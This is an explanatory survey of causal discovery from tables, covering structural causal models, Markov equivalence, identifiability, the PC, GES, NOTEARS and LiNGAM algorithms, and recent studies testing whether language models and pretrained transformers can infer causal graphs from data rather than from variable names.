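# Inferring causal structure from tables with pretrained models, and testing the claim against statistical baselines

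## What can a table reveal about cause and effect?

Causal discovery is the task of working out from data which variables directly cause which others. The input is usually a table with a row for each patient, cell or region and a column for each measurement. The output is a *causal graph*, a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. Researchers have developed statistical methods for this task since about 1990, mainly for settings where an experiment would be impossible or unethical. More recently, they have also trained neural networks for it and tried using general-purpose language models. All of these methods have mathematical limits. Some tables fit two opposite causal explanations equally well, and adding more rows would not show which one is correct.

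A table records association. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) retell a classic example in *Causal Foundation Models*. European regions with more storks also tend to have higher human birth rates, so a model that predicts births from storks will do well across those regions, but its predictions would be badly wrong if a government imported storks. Predicting births in a region as it stands is a different problem from predicting them after somebody has changed the number of storks. Without further assumptions, the table alone does not show whether the two have the same answer.

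### Causal graphs and the equations behind them

The standard formal object is the *structural causal model* (SCM), which consists of a causal graph and one equation per variable. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, write each equation as Xⱼ = fⱼ(PAⱼ, Nⱼ), where PAⱼ are the direct causes, or "parents", of Xⱼ, and Nⱼ is a random noise term independent of the other noise terms. The graph has an arrow from each parent to Xⱼ. It may contain no loops, so it is called a *directed acyclic graph* (DAG). The *skeleton* is the same graph without arrowheads, which shows which variables are directly linked but not the direction of each link.

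An *intervention* replaces one of the equations and leaves the others alone. Take a chain X→Z→Y in which every variable has mean 0 and variance 1, with Z = 0.8X + noise and Y = 0.8Z + noise. If we observe a row with Z = 1, we should expect X to be about 0.8, because high values of X tend to produce high values of Z. If we instead set Z to 1, we should expect X to be 0, its ordinary average, because Z no longer depends on X. Y averages 0.8 in both cases. Rows collected without interfering are *observational data*, and rows collected after an intervention are *interventional data*. Most tables are observational, and the limits below apply to those.

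A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables. A confounder with its own column does no special harm, but a hidden one can ruin the analysis. Suppose an unrecorded variable Z causes both X and Y, and neither X nor Y affects the other. X and Y will still vary together. Peters and colleagues point out that no causal graph over X and Y alone correctly predicts the effects of interventions here, because an arrow in either direction implies an effect that does not exist, and the absence of an arrow implies that the two are unrelated. Most of the methods below assume *causal sufficiency*, which means that there are no hidden confounders.

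Two more assumptions connect the graph to the table, and both rest on a rule for reading graphs called *d-separation*. Association can travel along a path of links in either direction. Holding a middle variable Z fixed blocks the path if Z sits in a chain (→Z→) or a fork (←Z→). A *collider*, where two arrowheads meet (→Z←), blocks the path unless Z or something it causes is held fixed. The *Markov* assumption is that two variables are independent in the data whenever the graph blocks every path between them. This holds automatically for data from an SCM with independent noise terms. *Faithfulness* is the converse assumption that every independence in the data reflects blocked paths in the graph rather than coincidence.

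Two variables can be independent by coincidence, though, even when one causes the other. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which X raises Y directly with strength 2 and also lowers it, through two intermediate variables, with strength 2. The effects cancel, so X and Y are independent, and a method that relies on faithfulness wrongly deletes the arrow between them. *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm* (Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2008) notes that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths are drawn at random from a continuous range. But Peters and colleagues cite simulations in which many distributions come close to violating faithfulness, and in a table of a few hundred rows a near-cancellation looks much like an exact one.

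### A chain, a collider and a test

Return to the chain X→Z→Y with correlations of 0.8 along each link. Correlations multiply along a linear chain, so X and Y correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The next step is to find out how much of that 0.64 survives when Z stays fixed. The *partial correlation* answers this:

ρ(X,Y | Z) = (ρ(X,Y) − ρ(X,Z)·ρ(Y,Z)) / √((1 − ρ(X,Z)²)(1 − ρ(Y,Z)²))

For the chain, the numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, because X is related to Y only through Z. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence. For other distributions, the partial correlation can be zero even when a nonlinear dependence remains.

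In a collider X→Z←Y, X and Y are independent causes of Z, so the correlation between them is 0. If each correlates with Z at 0.6, holding Z fixed changes the correlation between X and Y to (0 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.36) = −0.36/0.64, or about −0.56, which is strongly negative. This happens because X and Y both raise Z, so among rows with the same Z, a row with a high X generally has a low Y.

So in the data, holding Z fixed removes the relation between X and Y in the chain but creates one in the collider.

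Correlations in real tables are almost never exactly zero, so a method needs a rule for when to treat a small one as zero. The usual choice for Gaussian data is the *Fisher-z test*. It converts the sample correlation r (partial or plain) into z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)), whose random error depends almost entirely on the sample size. With n rows and k variables held fixed, the test rejects independence at the 5 per cent level if √(n − k − 3)·|z| exceeds 1.96. If a table of 100 rows had exactly the correlations above, the 0.64 between the ends of the chain would give a statistic of about 7.5, and the −0.56 in the collider about 6.2, both far above the threshold. At the same sample size, the test would not reject independence for a plain correlation smaller than roughly 0.2 in absolute value. Failing to reject independence is weak evidence that a link is absent, but the algorithms that use the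 test treat it as grounds for removing the link.

### Graphs that no independence test can separate

Two other graphs can produce the same correlations as the chain. Reversing both arrows gives X←Z←Y, and making Z a common cause gives X←Z→Y. With the same link strengths, the three correlations in each are again 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64. Verma and Pearl (1990) explain why in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*. A model with the arrow a→b needs P(a) and P(b|a), and a model with b→a needs P(b) and P(a|b). Both products equal P(a, b), so anyone who has the probabilities for one model can compute those for the other. The collider can't be converted this way because it is the only one of the four graphs in which X and Y are independent before conditioning on Z.

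Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a *Markov equivalence class*. Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs belong to the same class if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly linked. These colliders are the only local pattern whose arrowheads independence tests can establish.

Colliders can also determine the direction of other links. Suppose the tests have established X→Z←Y, and Z is also linked to W, which has no direct link to X or Y. If the arrow ran W→Z, then X→Z←W would be another collider, and the tests would have detected it. They did not, so the arrow must run Z→W. Applying rules like this until nothing changes gives a partly directed graph, known as a *completed partially directed acyclic graph* or CPDAG. A link has an arrow in the CPDAG if it points the same way in every graph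 in the class, and is left undirected otherwise.

The number of causal graphs that a table leaves possible varies enormously. *Learning Equivalence Classes of Bayesian-Network Structures* (Chickering, 2002) reports a count by Gillispie and Perlman in which the ratio of graphs to equivalence classes levels off at about 3.7 once there are ten variables or so. Some classes are much larger than this average. If ten variables all have direct links to one another, there are no informative colliders, and the class has 10! members (about 3.6 million), one for every possible causal order.

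### The linear Gaussian pair

With only two columns, X and Y, there is no third variable to hold fixed, so independence tests can show that X and Y are related but not the direction of causation. In the most familiar statistical model, examining the numbers in more detail does not reveal the direction either.

Let X be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y = 0.8X + N, where N is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 0.36. Y then has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its correlation with X is 0.8. Now suppose instead that Y is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that X = 0.8Y + N′, where N′ is independent noise with the same distribution as N. The means, variances and correlation are the same as before. Because these completely determine a joint Gaussian distribution, no table of X and Y values can show which mechanism produced it. Peters and colleagues show that the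 reversal works for any slope and any noise variance, although the backward slope generally differs from the forward one.

The same tie appears when graphs are scored. Many methods score a proposed graph by the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which is the log-likelihood of the data under the best-fitting parameters, minus (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of rows. This score is a sum of *local scores*, one for each variable given its proposed causes. For a Gaussian variable, the part of the log-likelihood that depends on the graph is −(n/2) times the log of the variance unexplained by the variable's proposed causes. If s²(X) and s²(Y) are the sample variances and r is the sample correlation, the graph X→Y leaves unexplained variances of s²(X) for X and s²(Y)(1 − r²) for Y, while Y→X leaves s²(Y) for Y and s²(X)(1 − r²) for X. The product of the two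 variances is the same for both graphs, as is the number of parameters, so the graphs have equal BIC scores.

This equality is exact in every sample. With 1,000 rows and a correlation of 0.8, BIC gives the two arrows the same score, about 507 points above a graph with no arrow. Chickering calls the general property *score equivalence* and notes that BIC and several other common criteria assign the same score to all graphs in a Markov equivalence class.

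### How noise and curvature break the tie

Chickering says the equivalence holds if a graph constrains the data only through independences. If an analyst also assumes something about the form of the equations, the graph can constrain the data in other ways.

Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, introduced LiNGAM, a model that keeps the linear equations but drops the Gaussian noise. A small example shows why the change matters. Let X be uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y = X + N, with N uniform on the same range. In the forward direction, subtracting X from Y leaves N, which has the same spread whatever X is. In the backward direction, the best linear prediction of X is Y/2, and the leftover is X − Y/2. When Y is 2, its maximum, X must be 1 and the leftover is 0. When Y is 0, both X and the leftover can be anything from −1 to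 1. The leftover is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it, so no equation of the form "X = slope × Y + independent noise" could have produced these data. For a linear relationship between two variables, a valid backward equation exists only if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian.

For larger tables, Shimizu and colleagues use the fact that every column is a weighted sum of the noise terms. Independent component analysis, a technique for unmixing signals, recovers those weights from non-Gaussian data, but not the order or scale of the noise terms. Because the graph has no loops, the noise terms can be matched to columns in only one way, and the coefficients and a causal order follow from that matching. LiNGAM returns a complete directed graph with a coefficient on every arrow. It requires linearity and no hidden confounders, but not faithfulness. Shimizu and colleagues offer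 tests that can expose a bad fit, but say that observational data can never fully confirm the assumptions.

A curved relationship can also reveal causal direction, as non-Gaussian noise can. An *additive-noise model* has the form Y = f(X) + N, where f may be any function and N is independent of X. Suppose Y = X² + N, where X and N are both Gaussian. When Y is large, X is probably near either the positive or the negative square root of Y, so its values fall into two clusters. When Y is near 0, they fall into one. A function of Y plus noise independent of Y cannot produce this change from one cluster to two.

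Hoyer and colleagues first proved the two-variable result, and Peters and colleagues extended it to many variables. If the cause and the noise are both Gaussian, only a linear function permits a reversal. Other distributions allow some exceptions, but these are rare. For a given function and noise distribution, the distributions of the cause that allow a reversal fit into a three-dimensional space, while the space of all continuous distributions has infinitely many dimensions. A graph is *identifiable* if no model in the assumed class with a different graph could have produced the same distribution. The linear Gaussian case, for decades the default in applied statistics, is an exception because the direction of cause and effect is not identifiable.

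In practice, an analyst fits a curve in each direction and checks which set of residuals is independent of its input. The theorems behind this test assume unlimited data. When the curve is slight and the noise is nearly Gaussian, both directions fit almost equally well, and it may take a great many rows to tell them apart. Real mechanisms also may not add their noise at the end. To test such methods on real data, Mooij and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, assembled 100 cause-effect pairs from 37 datasets in fields such as meteorology, medicine and engineering.

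### Three standard algorithms

Three older algorithms recur as the yardstick for pretrained models.

PC, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991, uses independence tests. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link as soon as a test fails to reject independence, first with nothing held fixed, then with one neighbour held fixed, then two, and so on. For each deleted link, it stores the set of variables that separated the pair. When X and Y are both still linked to Z but not to each other, PC checks whether Z is in the stored set for X and Y. If it isn't, Z must be a collider, and PC draws arrowheads from X and Y into Z. Orientation rules like the one for W above then direct as many of the remaining links as they can. The output is a CPDAG, so some links usually remain undirected. Kalisch and Bühlmann proved that for Gaussian data the skeleton becomes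 correct as the number of rows grows, even with far more variables than rows, provided that each variable has few neighbours and the real partial correlations are not too weak. In one of their simulations, 91 per cent of the links PC found were real.

A single wrong test can make PC reverse an arrow, which is a worse error than a missing link. Faltenbacher and colleagues describe a chain X→Y→Z whose coefficients are both 0.2, so X and Z have a correlation of only about 0.04. With 1,000 rows, the Fisher-z statistic would typically be around 1.2, well under the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. PC then deletes the link between X and Z with nothing held fixed. Because Y is not in the stored set, PC declares Y a collider, which reverses the arrow from Y to Z. Nothing in PC's own record of tests contradicts the mistake. Faltenbacher and colleagues report the same failure in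 most simulations even with 10,000 rows. This is a higher failure rate than the Fisher-z formula implies at the 5 per cent level, since the typical statistic at that size is near 3.9, so their result presumably reflects a stricter threshold or a different test.

GES, short for greedy equivalence search, uses scores instead of tests. It starts with no links. In a forward phase it repeatedly adds the link that raises the score most, until no addition helps, and in a backward phase it does the same with deletions. Each step moves between whole equivalence classes, so GES also returns a CPDAG. Chickering (2002), in *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search*, proved that GES finds the right class given enough data, provided that a faithful graph exists. The proof relies on the fact that, in large samples, adding an arrow raises a score such as BIC if the two variables are dependent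 given the existing causes, and lowers it if they are not. Such scores therefore carry much the same information as independence tests.

With finite data, GES tends to add links that do not belong. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2025), in *Less Greedy Equivalence Search*, examined one decision in a four-variable problem across 100 simulated tables of 1,000 rows each. In 31 tables, the best-scoring addition joined two variables that have no direct link. Their variant of GES skips a pair of variables once any score implies that they are conditionally independent, and it cut structural errors by up to half.

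NOTEARS, introduced in *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018), puts the strength of every possible arrow into one matrix W and adjusts all the entries together instead of stepping from graph to graph. It minimises the squared error from predicting each column of the table as a weighted sum of the others, plus an optional penalty that favours few arrows. To rule out loops, it requires h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d to be zero, where W∘W squares each entry and d is the number of variables. This function adds up all the closed loops in the graph, weighted by their strength, and is zero only if there are none. With two variables and strengths a for X→Y and b for Y→X, h(W) is 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if a or b is zero. Because h is smooth, ordinary numerical optimisers can handle the constraint. NOTEARS then sets small entries to zero and returns a single directed graph with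 weights.

NOTEARS returns a single graph, with arrowheads that PC and GES would leave undecided, but these can depend on the variables' units. In the linear Gaussian pair, with the penalty switched off, the total squared error per row for X→Y is the variance of X plus the variance left in Y after predicting it from X. For Y→X, it is the variance of Y plus what is left in X. The total is always smaller for the graph whose arrow runs from the variable with less variance to the one with more. If X has variance 1 and Y = 0.8X + noise of variance 0.1, then Y has variance 0.74, and the total is 1.10 for the true direction and about 0.87 for the false one. Changing the units of Y can reverse this result. Zheng and colleagues cite proofs that the least-squares optimum recovers a true graph, but the pair shows that such proofs need some condition on the noise variances. Their algorithm also guarantees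 only a stationary point, where small adjustments no longer help, although in their tests with ten variables it often landed close to the real optimum. Ejaz and Bareinboim accordingly list NOTEARS among the methods that lack the large-sample guarantee of GES.

### Scoring a predicted graph

Suppose the true graph is the chain X→Z→Y and a method predicts X→Z←Y. *Precision* is the share of predicted arrows that are correct, here one of two. *Recall* is the share of true arrows that the method found, also one of two. *Directed-edge F1* is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals 0.5. The same prediction scores 1 on the skeleton, which ignores the direction of the arrows.

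*Structural Hamming distance* (SHD) is the number of links one must add, remove or reverse to turn the prediction into the truth. Lower is better, and this prediction has an SHD of 1. On a well-known table of protein measurements with 11 variables and 20 accepted arrows, Zheng and colleagues report an SHD of 22 for both NOTEARS and a fast version of GES, which is worse than the 20 an empty graph would have scored.

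Some methods give each possible arrow a probability instead of a yes or no. For these, *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen true arrow ranks above a randomly chosen false one. The three-variable example has six possible arrows, two of them true, so there are eight pairs of one true and one false arrow. A method that ranks the true X→Z first, the false Y→Z second and the true Z→Y third orders seven of the eight pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.875. Random guessing averages 0.5. All three measures can make a poor method look good, depending on how many arrows the true graph has and what the method is compared with.

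### Three kinds of pretrained model

A "pretrained" model is one that was trained before it was given the table. Recent work on causal discovery uses the word, and sometimes "language model", for three different things.

The most familiar pretrained model is a general text model, like those behind chatbots. A user can give it column names, such as altitude and temperature, and ask which causes which. The model can then draw on what people have written about mountains and weather, which may well be correct but does not come from the table. If the user instead removes the names and supplies only numbers, either raw rows or summaries such as correlations, the model has the same evidence as PC or LiNGAM, and the limits above apply in full.

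A sequence model trained on rows of test results uses the machinery of language models for a narrower task, labeling the direction of a link between two variables. It learns from many records with known answers. Each record lists the pair of variables tested, what the test held fixed, the result, and perhaps the local scores for each direction. The input limits what the model can infer, because independence test results cannot distinguish two Markov equivalent graphs, and adding Gaussian BIC scores does not help.

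Another approach trains transformers on whole simulated tables. A transformer is a neural network that can relate every part of its input to every other part, and here the input is the table's cells. Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024) study one called CSIvA in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*. They generate 15,000 tables of 1,500 rows, each from an SCM whose graph they know, and train the network to give the true graph as high a probability as possible. The trained network can then infer a graph from a new table in a single pass, without a search or explicit tests. This is called *amortised causal discovery* because the computation used in training is spread over every later use. The causal foundation models that Stith and colleagues describe have a similar design, but they estimate how large an effect a given treatment has on a given outcome instead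 of drawing a graph.

A network that receives the whole table has access to the features that LiNGAM and additive-noise models use, such as skewed noise or residuals whose spread changes. In principle, it can therefore distinguish between causal structures in the same equivalence class, but only when the mechanisms behind the table produce such features. A linear Gaussian pair has none, so if a network confidently predicts a causal direction for one, that prediction must come from its training.

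## Can a general language model find causes in the numbers it is shown?

When a language model picks the right cause in a table, it could have worked out the answer from the numbers or relied on what it learned about the variables from its training texts. To separate these sources, researchers hide the column names, withhold the numbers, or make the two conflict. In most of these experiments, the names account for nearly all of the model's success. Without the names, models do moderately better than chance at best.

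### Answers from the column names

Mooij and colleagues assembled the Tübingen pairs, a set of 100 cause-effect pairs that became an early test for language models. Each pair has two columns of numbers and an accepted causal direction, which is based on what people know about the variables, for example that altitude affects temperature and not the other way round. Someone who sees the variables' names can therefore often answer without the numbers, whereas a statistical method receives only the numbers.

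In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues put variable names into a question template and asked GPT models to pick the cause. GPT-3 and GPT-4 beat the best statistical methods on several public datasets, as Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) recount in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*. But the GPT models were given variable names rather than the data the statistical methods used, so the result showed that names are informative, not that GPT-4 could analyse a table.

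GPT-4 had probably also seen the test material before. When Kıcıman and colleagues gave it part of a table from the Tübingen dataset, it reproduced 61 per cent of the rest. This does not prove that GPT-4 had memorised which variable in each pair was the cause, but the pairs cannot serve as a test on unseen data. Other benchmarks may have the same problem. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that models recalled far more variable names from Sachs, the table of protein measurements described earlier, than from five other benchmarks. Low recall is only weak evidence that a model has not seen a benchmark, because it may have seen the benchmark without being able to list its variables.

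Outsiders can't search the training text of closed models, so Feng and colleagues used OLMo and BLOOM, two open models with searchable training collections. The phrase "smoking causes lung cancer" occurs 13,652 times in OLMo's collection, and "lung cancer causes smoking" occurs 99 times. Across the two collections, correct causal statements were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones. Feng and colleagues then grouped causal relations by frequency and averaged each model's scores within each group. When OLMo judged the direction of 1,900 common-sense relations and their reversals, the rank correlation between frequency and F1 was 0.83. However, correlations between group averages tend to look stronger than correlations between individual cases, and frequently mentioned relations may also be easier for other reasons.

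In a further experiment, Feng and colleagues avoided the second problem by inventing 100 causal relations between things that do not exist, such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted statements of each relation into ordinary documents between 0 and 1,000 times. After fine-tuning on these documents, OLMo was more accurate about the relations that appeared more often. No measurements of these things exist, so repetition in text was enough to produce correct causal answers.

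### Hiding the names or the numbers

In *Is Knowledge All Large Language Models Needed for Causal Reasoning?*, Cai, Liu and Song (2024) asked five language models to list the causal pairs in nine datasets, each with 4 to 12 variables and an accepted causal graph. Each model answered with both the variable names and the numbers, with only the names, with only the numbers, and with neither. To hide the names, the researchers replaced them with nonsense words such as "bryoto" and "nienet". They also shuffled the column order, because the models tended to list each column as a cause of the next.

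GPT-4 Turbo's average F1 over the nine datasets was 0.69 with names and numbers, 0.70 with names only, 0.24 with numbers only and 0.25 with neither. The numbers made almost no difference, whether or not the model also had the names.

The older GPT-4 seemed to get some information from the numbers, averaging 0.31 with numbers only and 0.10 with neither names nor numbers. But drawing the correct number of arrows at random would average about 0.20 on these datasets, so much of the apparent gain comes from GPT-4's unusually low score with neither source. Adding the numbers to the names lowered its average from 0.68 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues conclude that the models have a limited ability to discover causes from numbers alone, which is fair for GPT-4 but generous for GPT-4 Turbo.

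Real datasets are also an imperfect test because their numbers may not determine the causal graph. Cai and colleagues therefore simulated pairs of variables using linear equations with non-Gaussian noise, the setting in which LiNGAM can identify the causal direction. They chose equations that contradicted common sense, for example by computing a father's height from his child's height plus noise. LiNGAM found the simulated direction every time. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw the data with the variable names, had an accuracy between 0 and 0.50 depending on the dataset. When it was given simplified instructions for LiNGAM, it did not do much better, and its accuracy ranged from 0.05 to 0.40.

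An accuracy near zero on a question with two possible directions suggests that the model was following the column names. This is not unreasonable, since a person who saw a table in which children's heights appeared to determine their fathers' would probably doubt the table. The reversed pairs therefore show whether the model relies on the names or the numbers, while the nonsense names are a better test of what it can compute. GPT-4's written reasoning about columns with nonsense names was not encouraging either. It estimated a correlation, often wrongly, and then inferred a direction from it, in one case apparently because of the order of the columns. A correlation is the same in both directions, so even a correct estimate could not have shown which column was the cause.

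### Sample rows in the prompt

Susanti and Färber (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Can LLMs Leverage Observational Data?* They put 100 rows of data into GPT-4's prompt and tested it on three small public networks about lung disease, cancer and public transport. In one format, GPT-4 judged each pair of variables separately. In the other, it first listed the variables that nothing else in the table causes, then the variables that each of those causes, and so on. Adding the rows raised F1 by 0.04 to 0.11 in all six combinations of network and format.

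The variable names stayed visible throughout, and a prompt about bronchitis and dyspnoea (shortness of breath) described the model as an assistant to a lung disease expert. The rows may still have helped, but the experiment had no control that shuffled the values within each column, which would have kept the prompt's format while destroying the relationships between variables. The networks are also tiny. Asia, the lung disease network, has only eight arrows, so finding one more changes F1 by about as much as the largest gain. Each score averages only four queries.

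Susanti and Färber also report that their method beat two statistical baselines, PC and GES, by up to 0.52 in F1. Both baselines were given up to 1,000 rows and did poorly, scoring between 0.25 and 0.50. The largest lead was on Asia, where GPT-4 scored 0.90 with rows and GES scored 0.38. But GPT-4 scored 0.85 without any rows, so 0.47 of the 0.52 came from the variable names.

### Giving the model the output of an algorithm

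If language models are bad at calculating statistics from long lists of numbers, ordinary software can calculate them instead. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, ran seven algorithms, including PC, GES and two versions of LiNGAM, on data from the Asia network and put the resulting graphs into the prompt. They used three kinds of column names: the real ones, random strings, and the real ones shuffled, so that the X-ray results might be labelled "smoking". The table shows F1 scores when the prompt also contained 200 rows of data.

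| Model | Real names, rows only | Real names, rows and graphs | Random names, rows only | Random names, rows and graphs | Shuffled names, rows and graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| o4-mini | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With the real names, o4-mini drew the complete Asia graph even without any rows of data. With random names and 200 rows, it scored 0.05. Adding the algorithms' graphs to the prompt raised every model's score in the random-name condition, but no model matched the 0.41 that the algorithms scored alone. With shuffled names, the algorithms scored 0.36. GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini scored only 0.13 and 0.15 when given those graphs, presumably because they relied on the misleading names.

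The algorithms ignore names, so the difference between their scores of 0.41 and 0.36 gives an idea of how much these scores vary by chance. They are also an easy baseline to beat, since LiNGAM assumes continuous variables and Asia's are all yes-or-no.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to rely on the statistics. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on pairs of variables accompanied by LiNGAM's results. On new pairs, its answers matched LiNGAM's in every case where the results pointed to a definite answer. A short lookup rule could do the same, so the model learned which source to rely on, while LiNGAM still did the causal inference.

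Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on thousands of altered versions of datasets from four networks, together with the algorithms' output. With real names, it scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on all four, far above the algorithms. The test rows were new, but the model had trained on the same four graphs, so it could have memorized the answers. With shuffled names it scored between 0.46 and 0.79, still better than the algorithms. Names alone can't explain that result, but the model might have matched an algorithm's rough graph to one of the four graph shapes it had learned in training. Only a test on unfamiliar graphs could rule this out.

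### What the language model adds

The strongest argument for combining the two sources is that they make different mistakes. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou (2026) tested this on 26 networks with 8 to 70 variables. Three algorithms analysed simulated tables of 10,000 rows, while three language models saw only descriptions of the variables. Each source gave the probabilities that each possible link pointed one way, pointed the other way, was undirected or was absent. Kitson and Constantinou then averaged the two sources' probabilities with equal weight.

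The algorithms found 80 per cent of the true links and the language models 60 per cent. Of the links each found, the language models gave the right direction for 96 per cent and the algorithms for 77 per cent. This pattern is expected in theory, because independence tests can establish that two variables are linked but often cannot determine the direction, while knowledge about the variables can. The combined graph had a higher F1 than the better of the two sources in 22 of the 26 networks, with an average gain of 0.056.

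The 96 per cent probably overstates the advantage, because the language models were judged on a smaller set of links and may have found the more obvious ones. Some information about the benchmarks may also have leaked to the models being tested. To prevent them from recognising a benchmark, Kitson and Constantinou had another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, rename and describe the variables. But Claude wrote the descriptions with access to the original network definition, including the true graph. It renamed "Asia" to "endemic_travel" in a domain called "respiratory_diagnosis", which a model familiar with the network might still recognise.

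In *DMCD*, a system by KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.2 first drafts a causal graph from the names, descriptions and units of the variables. Software then runs independence tests and lists where the draft and the data disagree, and GPT-5.2 decides which changes to make. On six meteorological variables, DMCD had an F1 of 0.75, against 0.50 for PC, the best of the earlier methods. On a simulated chemical plant with 33 variables, DMCD scored 0.21 and PC scored 0.18. The scores for the other methods come from earlier publications.

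KaPatel and colleagues give no score for the draft before testing, so we don't know how much the data contributed. One of their experiments suggests it contributed little. When they replaced the chemical plant's descriptions with labels such as X1 and X2 but kept the data and the tests, the F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.07, well below PC's score.

That experiment tested for memorisation, and on that question the results are more favourable to DMCD. GPT-5.2 could not complete sentences from the papers that introduced the benchmarks or identify the papers from the variables. With neutral labels and reworded descriptions, it still scored 0.79 on the meteorological data. It therefore seems to have reasoned from the meaning of the descriptions instead of reproducing a memorised graph. However, a domain expert drew the reference graph for that data, so a high score partly measures agreement with the expert's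 opinion.

### Newer models on anonymous columns

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, by Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), is the clearest recent test on tables with unnamed variables. It gives GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated linear Gaussian data with four to seven variables and only 15 to 50 rows. From observational data alone, Sonnet had a directed-edge F1 of 0.36, GPT-5.4 had 0.23 and the PC algorithm had 0.14. Random graphs, drawn without using the data, averaged 0.24.

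PC does worse than random graphs on this measure because it leaves most links undirected, and an undirected link earns no credit. Its skeleton was better than random, with an F1 of 0.62 against 0.47. GPT-5.4 reached 0.66 on the skeleton, so it extracted some information about which variables are linked, but its arrows were no better than random overall.

Sonnet's 0.36 is more interesting, because independence tests often cannot determine direction in linear Gaussian data. However, every variable within a difficulty level receives noise of the same variance, which gives an extra clue about direction. Suppose X and the noise in Y both have variance 1, and Y = X + noise, so Y has variance 2. A model in which Y causes X would need a variance of 2 for Y and a noise variance of 0.5 for X, which breaks the equal-variance rule. The variable with the lower variance is therefore the cause. Sonnet may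 have used this pattern, but Deb and colleagues did not include a baseline that sorts the columns by variance, so Sonnet's score is hard to interpret.

Deb and colleagues also let the models call tools for correlations, partial correlations and Fisher-z tests. This lowered directed-edge F1 to 0.13 for GPT-5.4 and 0.15 for Sonnet, mainly because the models drew fewer arrows. Some of that caution was appropriate, because independence tests cannot always determine an arrow's direction, but F1 gives no credit for it. When the models could also intervene on variables, Sonnet scored 0.32 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.23. PC followed by a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 0.43.

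Liu and Peng (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, study agents that must plan their own experiments in simulated systems without meaningful names. They attribute 94 per cent of the classified errors in linear systems, and 85 per cent in nonlinear ones, to the design of the experiments rather than the inferences drawn from them. This suggests that newer models are better at using well-chosen evidence than at collecting it, but it does not show how they would do with a fixed observational table.

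A brief search of the 2026 literature found no test in which a current model could write and run its own code on observational tables with anonymous columns. This gap is important because a model that can run code could use PC or LiNGAM instead of calculating partial correlations itself. A fair test would have to compare the model with those algorithms to show whether it chooses well among them or corrects their mistakes.

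### Who decides the arrows?

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models should have no influence on whether a causal arrow exists or which way it points. Part of the argument is that a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a structural causal model generates each variable from its direct causes. In a sentence about rain wetting the ground, which makes people walk carefully, a language model still takes "rain" into account when it predicts "carefully", even though wet ground is the only direct cause of the careful walking.

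This argument shows that training on text does not guarantee correct causal answers, but not that language models cannot give them. A model that receives the word "rain" can learn to give it no weight once the wet ground appears in the text, and it can describe a causal graph without using that graph to predict words.

Their objection to using a language model's output as a prior is stronger. Many hybrid methods score a graph by adding a term based on that output to a statistical score such as BIC. Wu and colleagues point out that the two terms may be on different scales, and that the sum may no longer split into the local scores that search methods such as GES rely on. Adding a log prior to a log likelihood is ordinary Bayesian practice, so the mismatch in scale arises only when the model's confidence is not a meaningful probability, which is often the case.

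More data can correct some of the resulting errors but not others. If the language model wrongly proposes a link, the evidence against it grows with the number of rows and eventually outweighs a fixed prior. But BIC gives both directions of a linear Gaussian pair the same score at every sample size, so even a slight preference from the language model would decide the direction, and more rows would not change it. Language models were good at supplying such directions for Kitson and Constantinou, which means their knowledge is most useful where the table cannot be used to check it.

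Wu and colleagues would still let a language model guide the search by suggesting starting graphs and changes, with decisions based on a score such as BIC. But this gives the model more influence than they intend. In their design, the model removes unlikely pairs from the search at the start, so a link between a removed pair cannot be found, however well it would score. When several graphs have equal scores, the model's suggestions can also determine which one the search returns.

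Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) set a similar limit in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, although they are more optimistic about what agents can do within it. Their online platform, causal-learn+, lets agents inspect a dataset, recommend algorithms, run the one the user selects and explain the result. The agents may not supply arrows, priors or constraints, because once textual knowledge has entered the search, nobody can easily tell whether an arrow came from the table, common belief or a hallucination. The platform also keeps the agent's suggestions separate from the user's decisions and the algorithm's output. The paper demonstrates the platform on a personality questionnaire with 50 items and nearly 20,000 responses, but does not measure whether users reach better graphs with an agent than without one.

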